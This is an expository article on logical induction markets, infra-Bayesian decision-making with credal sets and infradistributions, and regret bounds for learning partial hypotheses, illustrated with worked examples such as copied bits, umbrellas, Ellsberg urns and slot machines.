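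Suppose one bit arrives each day and every even-numbered bit copies the one before it. On each odd-numbered day, the market prices the sentence "the next bit equals this one". A trader buys a share whenever it costs 90 cents or less. The next day the share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains at least 10 cents. To keep its orders continuous, it also buys part of a share at prices between 90 and 90.5 cents. It never has more than one unsettled share, so it never risks more than 90.5 cents. If the price were 90 cents or less infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market, so the price can be that low only finitely often. The same argument works for any threshold below $1, so the price converges to $1.

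The trader makes no bets on the free bits, so it cannot lose money on them, whereas an ordinary hypothesis that treats them as fair coin flips can lose nearly all its weight. Another trader can keep the price of each copied bit close to the price of the original by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Once the market's prices reflect the value of the first bit in a pair, they also predict the second.

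The trader's losses must stay bounded in every plausible world, including worlds where the copying is about to fail. This is easy when each result arrives a day later. If the delays kept growing and the trader kept buying, its unsettled shares would pile up and its possible losses would have no limit. But if it waits for each share to settle before buying another, it can still make infinitely many profitable bets as long as the price keeps returning to 90 cents or less. So whatever the delay, the price is that low on only finitely many days, though the number of such days can be much larger with longer delays.

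### Counting mistakes

In an idealized market, a trader starts with 1/1024 of a dollar and stakes all its wealth on each pair in turn at a price of 90 cents. Each win multiplies its wealth by 1/0.9, so it reaches $1 after about 66 wins. If all the traders together have only about $1, the price cannot stay at 90 cents for longer than that.

The trading firm's algorithm gives a similar figure. A trader with a budget of $1 and a weight of 1/1024 in the firm can gain less than $3,072. If it starts by risking 50 cents and reinvests everything it wins, 83 wins on shares bought at 90 cents or less would push its gains past that limit, so the market can make this mistake at most 82 times after the trader enters. If the trader never held more than one share, the bound would be much weaker, at just under 30,720 mistakes.

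Bounds like this are central to a dispute over what the criterion is worth. Critics point out that it only distinguishes traders that can make unlimited profits from those that can't, and ignores how quickly the market corrects an error. One can replace a logical inductor's prices on the first billion days with nonsense, and the result is still a logical inductor. On any given day, only finitely many traders have entered the firm. If the algorithm stopped adding traders after some unimaginably large number, it would no longer satisfy the criterion, but its prices would be unaffected within anyone's lifetime. One critic compared this to looking for the root of an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order, which eventually gets as close to the root as one likes, whereas Newton's method does so in a few steps.

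Kosoy replied that no learner can guarantee to learn every pattern by a fixed date. If two hypotheses agree until a very late day, a learner can't distinguish them before then. Bayesian learning has the same limitation, and Blackwell and Dubins's original theorem on merging opinions doesn't give a convergence rate either. Kosoy also bounded each trader's gains in terms of its weight and largest possible loss, and compared this bound to the standard guarantees in online learning, which limit the number of mistakes but not when the last one occurs.

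This answers part of the objection. The algorithm limits the number of mistakes, though the criterion alone does not, and the limit depends heavily on the order and weights of the traders. Halving a reinvesting trader's weight allows six or seven more mistakes at a price of 90 cents. In the published algorithm, the kth trader on the list has a weight proportional to 2^−k. If the list is in order of program length, a 100-bit program comes after about 10^30 shorter ones, so the limit is nearly 10^31 mistakes. Giving it a weight of 2^−100 instead, as Solomonoff induction roughly does, would lower the limit to about 680, provided the algorithm also let the trader in sooner than its place on the list allows.

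Kosoy favours ordering traders by the length of their descriptions, arguing that simple patterns are more likely to matter. The critic agreed that results for a particular good ordering would be interesting and said they would show whether such methods could work in practice. In Solomonoff induction, the choice of universal computer changes the guarantees only by a constant factor or term. Kosoy did not know whether anything similar holds for logical inductors.

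Settlement delays weaken the reply further. The limit on a trader's gains restricts how many bets it can win, but the price may be wrong on many days between bets. Suppose the trader's jth bet settles on day 10^j. Its 66th win then can't come before day 10^66, and the price could be wrong on most of the days before that. Splitting its money among more bets doesn't help, because in some plausible world all the unsettled bets fail together.

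Garrabrant and colleagues show that theorems in general have no computable convergence rate, meaning that no computable function can give, for every theorem and every ε > 0, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Given such a function, one could decide whether a given sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day on which the price is lower than the function allows for a theorem. The second search succeeds for every unprovable sentence, because the limiting price of such a sentence is below $1. But no program can decide provability in Peano arithmetic, so the function cannot exist.

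Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as abysmal, though they do not specify it because it depends on how the algorithm lists traders and searches for prices. With 300 sentences, checking a single list of prices can involve more than 10^90 combinations of true and false. Users also cannot direct the algorithm to focus on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues present the algorithm as an ideal for comparison with practical methods, much as researchers use Solomonoff induction. They suggest trying a limited subject, a small collection of fast traders, and approximate prices found by standard optimization methods.

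### Prices that never change

A fixed list of prices can satisfy the criterion for one deductive process without any learning. Consider sentences about whole numbers that involve addition but not multiplication. A program can decide whether each such sentence is true, so it can price every true sentence at $1 and every false one at $0, and never change the prices. Suppose that on day n the deductive process lists all true sentences of up to 2ⁿ characters. Eventually, any efficient trader has time to write down only sentences that the process has already settled, and it gains nothing by trading them at their true values. These prices therefore meet the criterion, but only because the program supplied the answers in advance.

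This depends on a deductive process that settles sentences faster than traders can write them. For a theory like Peano arithmetic, which leaves infinitely many questions open, no constant list of prices can satisfy the criterion. There are 2^m possible strings of values for the first m of the symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, …, and exactly one is correct. If the prices of these strings don't add up to $1, a trader can make the same riskless profit every day. If they do, at least one string costs at most 2^−m dollars.

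A trader goes through all the strings in order. Each day it sells what it holds and buys a dollar's worth of the next string. The prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than that. When it reaches the cheapest string of m bits, its dollar buys at least 2^m shares, so the trader's net worth would be at least 2^m − 1 dollars in some plausible world. Since m has no upper limit, the trader exploits the market.

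The same argument applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor. A reasoner that used them from the first day would violate the criterion, although they are coherent and take account of every theorem. This suggests that the criterion is too strict in one respect. It counts gains in every plausible world, and the trader above makes its unlimited gains in a world to which the prices give probability zero.

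One possible repair is to count a trader's unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. Another is to require the trader's net worth to grow towards infinity, which would rule out the trader above because it is a dollar down on most days and only occasionally ahead. The second repair probably isn't enough, because a more careful trader also appears to meet this stricter requirement against constant prices.

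A different proposal is to require a method of setting prices to satisfy the criterion for every deductive process. The fixed list for addition would then fail, because it would be wrong about a process that used the same symbols for a different theory. The trading firm's algorithm would pass, because it takes the deductive process as an input. The proposal's author also reported an unpublished theorem that any method meeting a weaker criterion for every process, one that allows constant prices for some processes, also meets the original criterion for every process. The choice between the two criteria would then matter much less. The author stated the theorem from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions.

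## How infra-Bayesianism reasons with sets of probability distributions

The logical induction criterion concerns prices and gives no rule for choosing actions. Kosoy and Appel designed infra-Bayesianism for reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act, observe the results and collect rewards. Infra-Bayesian agents choose actions by comparing the worst cases their partial hypotheses allow.

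### Credal sets and the worst case

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents a partial hypothesis. With two outcomes, such as rain and no rain, a distribution is a single number and a credal set is an interval. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an interval from 0.3 to 0.45. An agent with this hypothesis about rain has no opinion on where in the interval the probability lies. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921.

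If f gives the reward for each outcome, its expectation under a credal set C is the lowest expected reward that any distribution in C gives:

E(f) = min over P in C of E_P(f).

The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expectation. Suppose taking an umbrella yields a reward of 0.6 in any weather, while going without yields 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. If rain has probability p, going without has an expected reward of 1 − p, which ranges from 0.55 to 0.7 over the interval. The worst case is 0.55, so the agent takes the umbrella.

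A Bayesian agent might instead average over the interval. With equal weight on every value, the probability of rain is 0.375 and going without the umbrella has an expected reward of 0.625, so the agent leaves it at home. Averaging fixes a probability that the set leaves open, as with the free bits in the copied-bits sequence. If the true probability of rain is 0.45, the agent expects 0.625 from going without the umbrella but gets 0.55 on average.

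A Bayesian who averaged over constant rain probabilities would, over many days, learn the right constant if there is one. The credal set instead contains every distribution over sequences of days in which the chance of rain, given the weather so far, stays between 0.3 and 0.45. The chance can change from day to day by any rule, even an uncomputable one. A computable prior over these distributions would again exclude uncomputable rules, an exclusion Kosoy described on AXRP as a Bayesian agent's "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple.

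A closed set contains its own limits, which guarantees that it has a worst distribution, whereas an interval without its endpoints has none. A convex set contains all averages of its distributions. Adding these averages does not change the agent's choices, because the expected reward under an average lies between the expected rewards under the distributions it combines, so the minimum stays the same. However, a single convex set cannot express some claims, such as that a coin's probability of heads is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4. Adding all the averages gives the whole range from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. The agent can avoid this by treating the two halves as separate hypotheses.

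Choosing by the worst case over a set of distributions is much older than infra-Bayesianism. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) traces it to Abraham Wald's work in 1950 and to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who in 1989 derived it from axioms about preferences.

### A prior over credal sets

An infra-Bayesian agent considers many partial hypotheses and gives each one a prior weight. It chooses a policy, which is a complete plan that fixes an action for every possible history of actions and observations. The value of a policy π is

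Σ wᵢ × (min over P in Cᵢ(π) of E_P(reward)),

where wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i, and Cᵢ(π) is the set of distributions over histories that the hypothesis allows if the agent follows π. The set depends on the policy because the agent's actions affect what happens.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel and Kosoy published under their online names, Diffractor and Vanessa, calls whatever picks the worst distribution "Murphy". Murphy can pick any distribution within each set but cannot change the weights on the sets. Suppose the agent gives a weight of one half to the hypothesis that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.45, and one half to a drier climate, where it is between 0.1 and 0.2. Going without an umbrella has a worst case of 0.55 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second. The average is 0.675, which beats the umbrella's 0.6. If the agent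 had merged the two hypotheses into a single interval from 0.1 to 0.45, the worst case would have been 0.55 and the agent would have taken the umbrella.

The agent can also combine its hypotheses into one credal set, as Kosoy explained on AXRP. The combined set contains every average, weighted by the prior, of one distribution from each hypothesis's set. In the example, this gives rain probabilities from 0.2 to 0.325, and the worst case for going without is again 0.675.

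Kosoy and Appel's policies are deterministic, so an agent can randomize its actions only by consulting a random number generator, which counts as part of the environment. They point out that the agent may not have a generator, that a real one may be biased or insecure, and that a partial hypothesis may not specify how the generator behaves.

### Why updating every distribution fails

The obvious way to update a credal set on an observation is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. An agent that updates this way and chooses actions by their worst-case expected utility can abandon a plan that it correctly judged best beforehand.

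An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Daniel Ellsberg made urns like this famous in 1961 by showing that people tend to prefer bets with known odds. The agent can choose one of two tickets for a single draw. One pays 1 if the ball is black or yellow, and the other pays 1 if it is red or yellow.

Let k be the number of black balls, anywhere from 0 to 60. "Black or yellow" wins with probability 60/90, or 2/3, whatever k is. "Red or yellow" wins with probability (90 − k)/90, which can be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore chooses "black or yellow".

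The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. Bayes' rule gives black a probability of k/(30 + k), which ranges from 0 to 2/3, and red a probability of 30/(30 + k), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The worst case is now 0 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", so the agent switches to "red or yellow". Its preference changes even though both tickets pay if the ball is yellow, so the agent has ruled out only the case in which its choice made no difference.

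The agent will swap tickets if it can. Holding "black or yellow" and swapping whenever the ball is not yellow pays in the same cases as "red or yellow", so the agent's guaranteed chance of winning falls from 2/3 to 1/3. An agent that foresaw this would want to prevent itself from swapping. Decision theorists call this a failure of dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to carry out the plan it judged best at the start.

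In the worst case for black, the urn has no black balls and 60 yellow ones, so the "black or yellow" ticket still has a 2/3 chance of winning before the draw. The reversal happens because, after the update, the agent counts the missing black balls against the ticket but no longer counts the extra yellow balls in its favour.

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) finds the same reversal in a less extreme urn of 120 balls, 40 of them black, where the probability of red ranges only from 1/4 to 5/12. The paper also shows that no rule can fix the problem by considering only what is still possible. The 90-ball urn shows why if we add two more tickets, "black" and "red", neither of which pays on yellow. Their worst cases before the draw are 0 and 1/3, so the agent prefers "red". Once yellow is excluded, choosing between these two tickets is the same as choosing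 between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". But the agent originally preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", so a rule that ignores the excluded outcome must contradict one of the two original preferences.

### Carrying the value of the excluded branch

Kosoy and Appel's update keeps two pieces of information that Bayes' rule discards: how probable each distribution made the observation, and how much reward the agent would have expected if something else had happened. Each distribution P becomes a pair (m, c). Here m is an unnormalized measure, which assigns a number to each remaining outcome but need not add up to one, and c is a constant. For an observation that leaves the outcomes in a set L,

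m(x) = P(x) for each x in L, and c = Σ P(x) × g(x) over each x outside L,

where g(x) is the reward the agent's plan would have received in outcome x. The expected reward of f is then Σ m(x) × f(x) + c, and the agent again takes the minimum over all the pairs.

For the tickets that pay on yellow, the distribution with k black balls becomes a measure of 30/90 on red and k/90 on black, with a constant of (60 − k)/90. The values after learning "not yellow" are

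"black or yellow": k/90 + (60 − k)/90 = 2/3

"red or yellow": 30/90 + (60 − k)/90 = (90 − k)/90, which is at least 1/3.

These values are the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps its ticket. Without the constant, "black or yellow" would be worth k/90, which can be zero, and the preference would reverse again. For tickets that don't pay on yellow, the constant is zero, so "black" is worth k/90, with a minimum of 0, and "red" is worth 1/3. These also match the original values.

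Another existing rule, maximum likelihood, keeps only the distributions that made the observation most probable and applies Bayes' rule to those. In the urn example, this leaves the distribution with 60 black balls. The table shows the worst-case values, before any rescaling, for each pair of tickets under the three rules, with the black ticket listed first.

| Tickets | Before the draw | Update every distribution | Maximum likelihood | Measures with a constant |
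|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black or yellow", "red or yellow" | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| "Black", "red" | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 1/3 |

The idea behind Kosoy and Appel's rule goes back to Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). As Pires explains, Gilboa and Schmeidler fix an outcome for the excluded event and compare two actions as if both would have led to that outcome had the event occurred. The function g serves the same purpose, so the two approaches rank actions the same way if they use the same outcome. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured the best possible prize, which they considered suitably pessimistic because any observation then disappoints the agent. This choice leads to the maximum likelihood rule, which is why that rule works in the urn when yellow pays the top prize and fails when yellow pays nothing. Kosoy and Appel instead set g to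 whatever the agent's plan would have earned under the excluded event. On AXRP, Kosoy described their main novelty as connecting imprecise probability, the existing theory of sets of distributions, with reinforcement learning.

The constant matters even when every distribution gives the observation the same probability, as an example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

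The best deterministic plan is always to say "tails", which has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Naming the side that came up earns 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent sees heads and updates both environments without the constants, it becomes indifferent, because each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The constants add the expected reward from the case where the coin lands tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" then has a worst-case value of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for saying "heads", so the agent follows its plan.

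This makes the right action depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. If it had planned, unwisely, to say "heads" after tails, the constants would be 0 and 0.25, and its best answer after heads would be "heads". Hanany and Klibanoff reach a similar conclusion using rules that update only some of the distributions, selected according to the available options and the agent's earlier choice. To show that this dependence is unavoidable, they add a third option, a sure payment of 19/36 if the ball is not yellow. No single updated set of distributions then preserves the agent's original choices in both problems.

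Pires defends updating every distribution. Her axioms include consequentialism, which requires that preferences after an event not depend on what would have happened otherwise. She also argues that a cautious agent should keep any distribution it cannot rule out, however improbable that distribution made the observation. The urn example shows that an agent with these preferences cannot both satisfy consequentialism and stick to its best plan. Sticking to the plan seems more important in Kosoy and Appel's setting, because the agent chooses a policy for the reward it guarantees and can lose that guarantee by departing from the policy. It also matters when other agents predict what this one would do.

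An agent can be consistent without updating if it chooses a policy at the start and follows it. Kosoy noted on AXRP that plain credal sets are enough for this. The update rule lets the agent work out its next action later and still reach the same answer.

### Infradistributions

After an update, a reward of zero in every remaining outcome can have a positive expectation because of the constants. Kosoy and Appel correct this by shifting and rescaling the values. Write E(f, g) for the original expectation of a reward that equals f on the remaining outcomes and g on the excluded ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the updated expectation is

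E(f | L) = (E(f, g) − E(0, g)) / (E(1, g) − E(0, g)).

With a single probability distribution, g cancels and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. With a credal set, g generally doesn't cancel, because changing it can change which distribution gives the lowest expected value.

An infradistribution is a closed convex set of pairs (m, c), normalized so that a reward of 0 everywhere has expectation 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere has expectation 1. The full definition adds some technical conditions, one of which requires the set to include every pair that would never lower an expectation, so that sets that always produce the same expectations have a single standard form. A credal set corresponds to the special case in which every measure m has total mass 1 and every constant c is 0.

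Kosoy prefers to think of an infradistribution as a function that takes a reward and returns its expectation. For an ordinary distribution, this function is linear, so the expectation of an average of two rewards is the average of their expectations. An infradistribution only has to be monotone, meaning that a higher reward never has a lower expectation, and concave, meaning that the expectation of an average is at least the average of the expectations. In the rain example, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains has an expectation of 0.3, and a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry has an expectation of 0.55. Holding half of each ticket pays 0.5 whether or not it rains, which is more than the average of 0.425, because the tickets have different worst cases and so hedge each other.

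A prior over infradistributions updates much like an ordinary prior. The agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its weight by E(1, g) − E(0, g), the denominator above. This factor is the probability of the observation for a single distribution, but for a set of distributions it measures how much the agent's rewards after the observation can affect its worst case. In the urn, it is 1 if yellow pays and 1/3 if yellow doesn't pay, the highest and lowest probabilities of "not yellow" in the set. A hypothesis's weight falls to zero if nothing the agent does after the observation could improve the worst case under that hypothesis. This can happen even if the hypothesis is true, so the new weights are not simply degrees of belief. They also depend on how much the agent's rewards after the observation matter to the worst case.

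### Learning a partial hypothesis

The worst-case value of a partial hypothesis is the highest expected reward that any policy can guarantee if the hypothesis is true. The agent's regret against the hypothesis is this value minus the expected reward that its own policy guarantees.

Learning takes time, so learnability is defined for agents that plan further and further ahead. Suppose a reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as one now, where γ is between 0 and 1, and the total is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the rewards from any fixed period of exploration matter less and less. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret against every hypothesis in the class tends to zero as γ approaches 1. The same policy has to work for all the hypotheses because the agent doesn't know in advance which are true.

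Some classes of hypotheses are not learnable. Suppose, for example, that an agent must press one of two buttons on its first move. One button gives it a reward of 1 every day, and the other ends all rewards forever. If the left button is safe under one hypothesis and the right button is safe under another, every deterministic policy has a regret of about 1 under one of them.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb's introduction to the framework, covers learnability for credal sets. The central result is that if a countable class of hypotheses is learnable, an agent learns it by choosing the policy with the highest value under any prior that gives each hypothesis a positive weight. This policy has the lowest weighted average regret. Since some family of policies learns the class, the lowest average must tend to zero. A hypothesis with weight w contributes at most the whole average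 regret r, so the regret against that hypothesis is at most r/w, which also tends to zero. For example, if the average regret is 0.0001, the regret against a hypothesis with weight 0.01 is at most 0.01.

This result does not require a hypothesis that describes the whole environment. If the environment satisfies a partial hypothesis, the agent's expected reward is at least its worst-case expectation under that hypothesis, and this expectation approaches the worst-case value. If several of its partial hypotheses are true, the guarantee holds for each of them, so the agent's expected reward is at least close to the highest of their worst-case values. Learnability alone sets no limit on how long this takes, which is what quantitative regret bounds address.

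### Whether worst-case choice is too pessimistic

An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages across hypotheses, so an alarming hypothesis with a small weight has a small effect. An agent that minimized over all possible worlds might be paranoid, since almost any action could lead to disaster in one of them. Suppose the infra-Bayesian agent gives weight w to a hypothesis on which rain can have any probability from 0 to 1, and the remaining weight to the dry climate. Going without an umbrella is worth 0 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second, for a weighted average of 0.8 × (1 − w). The agent takes the umbrella only if w is more than 1/4.

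The most extreme hypothesis allows nature to do anything, including withhold every reward. Every policy then has a worst case of zero, so the hypothesis does not affect how policies compare.

The agent assumes the worst only about the features a hypothesis leaves open. If its hypothesis is that every second bit copies the one before, it will bet on the copied bits at any odds that offer a profit but refuse an even bet on the others. The worst case is also only a lower limit on the expected reward, as Diffractor and Vanessa note, and the agent does better when the environment is not adversarial. If the umbrella were worth only 0.5, the agent would go without it, with a guaranteed expected reward of 0.55. If the probability of rain were 0.3, it would earn 0.7 on average.

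Caution can still reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the true probability of rain is always 0.35, and the agent's only hypothesis is the interval from 0.3 to 0.45. It takes the umbrella every day and earns 0.6, although going without would earn 0.65 on average. No amount of data changes this, because the hypothesis allows the chance of rain to rise tomorrow. Adding a narrower hypothesis, such as 0.33 to 0.37, solves the problem, because going without is worth at least 0.63 under that hypothesis. An agent that learns both hypotheses will eventually earn at least about 0.63 a day. How cautious the agent is in the long run therefore depends on how precise its true hypotheses are.

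One can also accept credal sets and reject the worst-case rule. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule selects the action that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best available action. In the original umbrella example, taking the umbrella can fall short by up to 0.1, when rain has probability 0.3, and going without it by up to 0.05, when rain has probability 0.45, so the rule favours going without. Kosoy defends the worst-case rule by arguing that other decision rules can be reduced to it and that agents can learn natural classes of hypotheses under it. It also suits zero-sum games, where an opponent wants the agent to do badly. These arguments are stronger for someone who wants guarantees than for someone who mainly cares about average performance in ordinary conditions.

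## Regret bounds when hypotheses describe only part of the environment

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) work out how fast an agent can learn partial hypotheses when it faces the same kind of decision many times. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe people's behavior, partly because people may adapt to the robot.

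### Models and regret

In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action a, sees an observation o and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on both. A model M is a partial hypothesis that assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. The environment assigns a distribution over observations to every history and action. M is true of the environment if this distribution lies in M(a) for every history and every action a. M can therefore be true of an environment that changes over time and reacts to the agent's earlier actions.

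Suppose the agent chooses between an old slot machine and a new one, each of which pays 1 or 0. Under model A, the old machine pays with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability at least 0.8. Under model B, the old machine is the same and the new one can do anything. If the new machine pays with probability 0.8 on some days and 0.95 on others, both models are true.

Write f(M, a) for the lowest expected reward that M allows for action a, and V(M) for the highest of these values over all actions, which is the model's worst-case value. In the example, V(A) is 0.8 and V(B) is 0.5. The agent's regret against M is

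regret(M) = max over environments of (T × V(M) − expected total reward),

where the maximum covers every environment of which M is true. If A is true, an agent that always plays the old machine has a regret of 0.3 per round. An agent that averages 0.8 meets the benchmark for A, even if it could have earned 0.95.

### Why the benchmark is not the best action in hindsight

Work on changing or hostile environments usually compares the agent with the best fixed choice in hindsight. This comparison works when each round is a single choice among a few options, but fails when a round is an episode of several steps and the choice is a policy for the whole episode.

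Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, studied games with T episodes of H steps in which the learner cannot see its opponent's moves. They proved that for any algorithm there is a game and an opponent that force a regret of at least the order of

min(√(2^H × T), T)

against the best policy in hindsight. Their game works like a combination lock. At each step, one state lies on the winning path and another lies off it, and the opponent swaps their labels at random in every episode. The learner sees only the labels, so it cannot tell whether its last choice was right until the reward arrives at the end. A fixed code of H bits determines the right choices, and finding it is as hard as finding one good slot machine among 2^H. With 20 steps, that means about a million.

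*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) contains a shorter argument of this kind, in which luck causes the regret. The opponent flips a fair coin at each of H steps, and the learner earns 1 if it guesses the last flip. No learner can expect to be right more than half the time. In hindsight, however, one can choose a policy that bases its guess on the earlier flips. If the number of episodes, T, is less than 2^(H−2), on average more than half have a sequence of earlier flips that occurs only once. The chosen policy can be right in all of those and in at least half of the others, so it earns an average of at least 3/4 per episode. The learner's expected regret is therefore at least T/4. With 20 steps, this remains true for up to about 262,000 episodes.

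If the opponent has to flip without seeing the guess, no policy can guarantee more than 1/2 in this game. A learner that guesses at random earns 1/2 on average, so its regret against the worst-case value is zero.

The worst-case value is a weaker benchmark than the value of the best policy in hindsight, so low regret against it is a weaker guarantee. If the opponent's coin always lands heads, the best policy in hindsight earns 1 per episode, but an agent with no hypothesis about the coin has no regret if it earns 1/2. To do better, it needs a partial hypothesis under which heads is more likely.

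### The decision-estimation coefficient

An agent that learns while acting sometimes has to choose an action that looks worse to test a model. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much reward the agent gives up by doing this for a given class of models. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced it for ordinary models, which give a single distribution for each action, and Appel and Kosoy extended it to credal sets.

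The definition uses the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q,

D²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ √(P(o) × Q(o)),

summed over observations. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no possible observation in common. The distance from a distribution to a credal set is the distance to the nearest member of the set, so it is zero for any distribution inside the set.

Let E be the agent's current estimate, which gives one distribution for each action. The coefficient is

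dec(ε, E) = min over p, max over μ, of Σ μ(M) × p(a) × (V(M) − f(E, a)),

where the sum covers all models and actions, and μ must satisfy

Σ μ(M) × p(a) × D²(E(a), M(a)) ≤ ε².

Here p is a probability distribution over actions, and μ assigns the models weights that sum to at most 1. The agent chooses p first, and then an imagined opponent chooses μ to favour models with high worst-case values. The opponent can favour these models only to the extent that the agent's actions would leave them hard to distinguish from the estimate. The coefficient of the whole class, dec(ε), is the largest value of dec(ε, E) over all estimates E.

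In the slot-machine example, suppose the agent estimates that the old machine pays with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.4. If it tries the new machine with probability q, its estimated reward falls by 0.1 × q. The imagined opponent puts weight w on model A, whose worst-case value is 0.3 above that of the old machine, and the rest on B. The quantity to minimize is then

0.3 × w + 0.1 × q.

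The squared distance between payout probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 is 0.088, so the opponent can raise w only until 0.088 × w × q reaches ε². Model B is consistent with the estimate and adds nothing toward this limit.

If the agent never tries the new machine, the opponent can put all its weight on A, and the result is 0.3 however small ε is. With ε = 0.1, the agent does best by trying the new machine 58% of the time, and the result is 0.117. With ε = 0.01, the best rate is 5.8%, and the result is 0.0117. For this estimate, the coefficient is proportional to ε.

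Models somewhat too far from the estimate still count, and one at twice the permitted squared distance can have a weight of one half. An earlier version of the coefficient ignored every model beyond a strict cutoff. With that version, Appel and Kosoy could not show any regret guarantee for the models beyond the cutoff. They call their own version the "fuzzy" coefficient.

### Turning estimates into actions

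The algorithm, Estimations to Decisions, also comes from Foster and colleagues. It relies on a separate estimator, which predicts the outcome of each action from past data. In each round:

1. The estimator produces its estimate E.
2. The agent finds the distribution p that achieves the minimum in the coefficient, using only the models it has not yet discarded.
3. It draws an action from p and sees the result.
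4. It discards any model whose squared distance from the estimates, averaged over p in each round and added up so far, exceeds a limit β.

The limit β is the estimator's inaccuracy bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared distance between the estimates and a true model stays below β for all T rounds, so the agent keeps that model. The algorithm sets ε² to β/T, the average squared distance allowed per round.

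The estimator also needs an optimism bound, α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rewards it predicts for the agent's actions exceed the true expected rewards by at most α in total. Accuracy ensures this for ordinary models but not for credal sets, as an example from Appel and Kosoy shows. Suppose an action earns at least 0.7 under a true model and in fact earns 0.8, but the estimator always predicts 0.9. The prediction lies inside the model's set, so its distance from the set is zero, but it is 0.1 too high in every round. An estimator that averages past outcomes may have an optimism bound proportional to T.

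Appel and Kosoy's main theorem is that, for every model M in the class,

regret(M) ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

The first term comes from bounding each round's shortfall, which is V(M) minus the estimated reward for a true model M. Let d be the squared distance between M and that round's estimate. If d is at most ε², the imagined opponent could have put all its weight on M, so the shortfall is at most dec(ε). If d is larger, the opponent could still have put a weight of ε²/d on M, so the shortfall is at most dec(ε) × d/ε². Either way, the shortfall is at most dec(ε) × (1 + d/ε²). The squared distances over all rounds add up to at most β, which is T × ε², so the total shortfall is at most 2T × dec(ε). The optimism bound covers the difference between estimated and true rewards. The last term covers the chance that one of the two bounds fails, since each failure adds at most T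 to the regret.

For a finite class of N models, Appel and Kosoy construct an estimator that works like a prediction market, with β = ln(2N/δ) and α on the order of √(T × ln(1/δ)). Suppose there are 1,000 models and the coefficient equals ε. With 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the three terms of the bound are about 700, 470 and 200, for a total of 0.137 per round. With a million rounds and δ = 0.001, they are about 7,600, 5,400 and 2,000, for a total of 0.015 per round. The number of models has little effect on the bound because it enters through a logarithm.

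There is also a lower bound, which shows that a large coefficient makes learning slow for any algorithm. It is considerably looser than the upper bound:

| Coefficient shrinks in proportion to | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none from this result |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

These figures leave out the regret from estimation. The two bounds together still determine which classes an agent can learn at a reasonable rate, meaning with regret below a power of T whose exponent is less than 1. Estimations to Decisions achieves this rate if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and a good enough estimator exists. No algorithm can achieve it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

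### Linear bandits with credal sets

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions, called arms, with no state that carries over between rounds. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies bandits in which each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. One example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and other traffic crosses both roads. The expected total number of leisure trips and the expected amount of crossing traffic are unknown constants, but the split between beach and cinema can change daily for any reason, including the weather and the lights themselves.

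Stochastic bandit methods assume that each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, but here the distribution changes with the split. Adversarial bandit methods allow the rewards to change but, when there are infinitely many arms, require the reward to depend on the arm in a regular way, such as linearly. That requirement can fail here, because drivers might all switch roads when a red light exceeds some length. Kosoy's method requires only that the constraints on the trip totals depend regularly on the arm. Its regret against the best timing for worst-case drivers grows roughly as √T.

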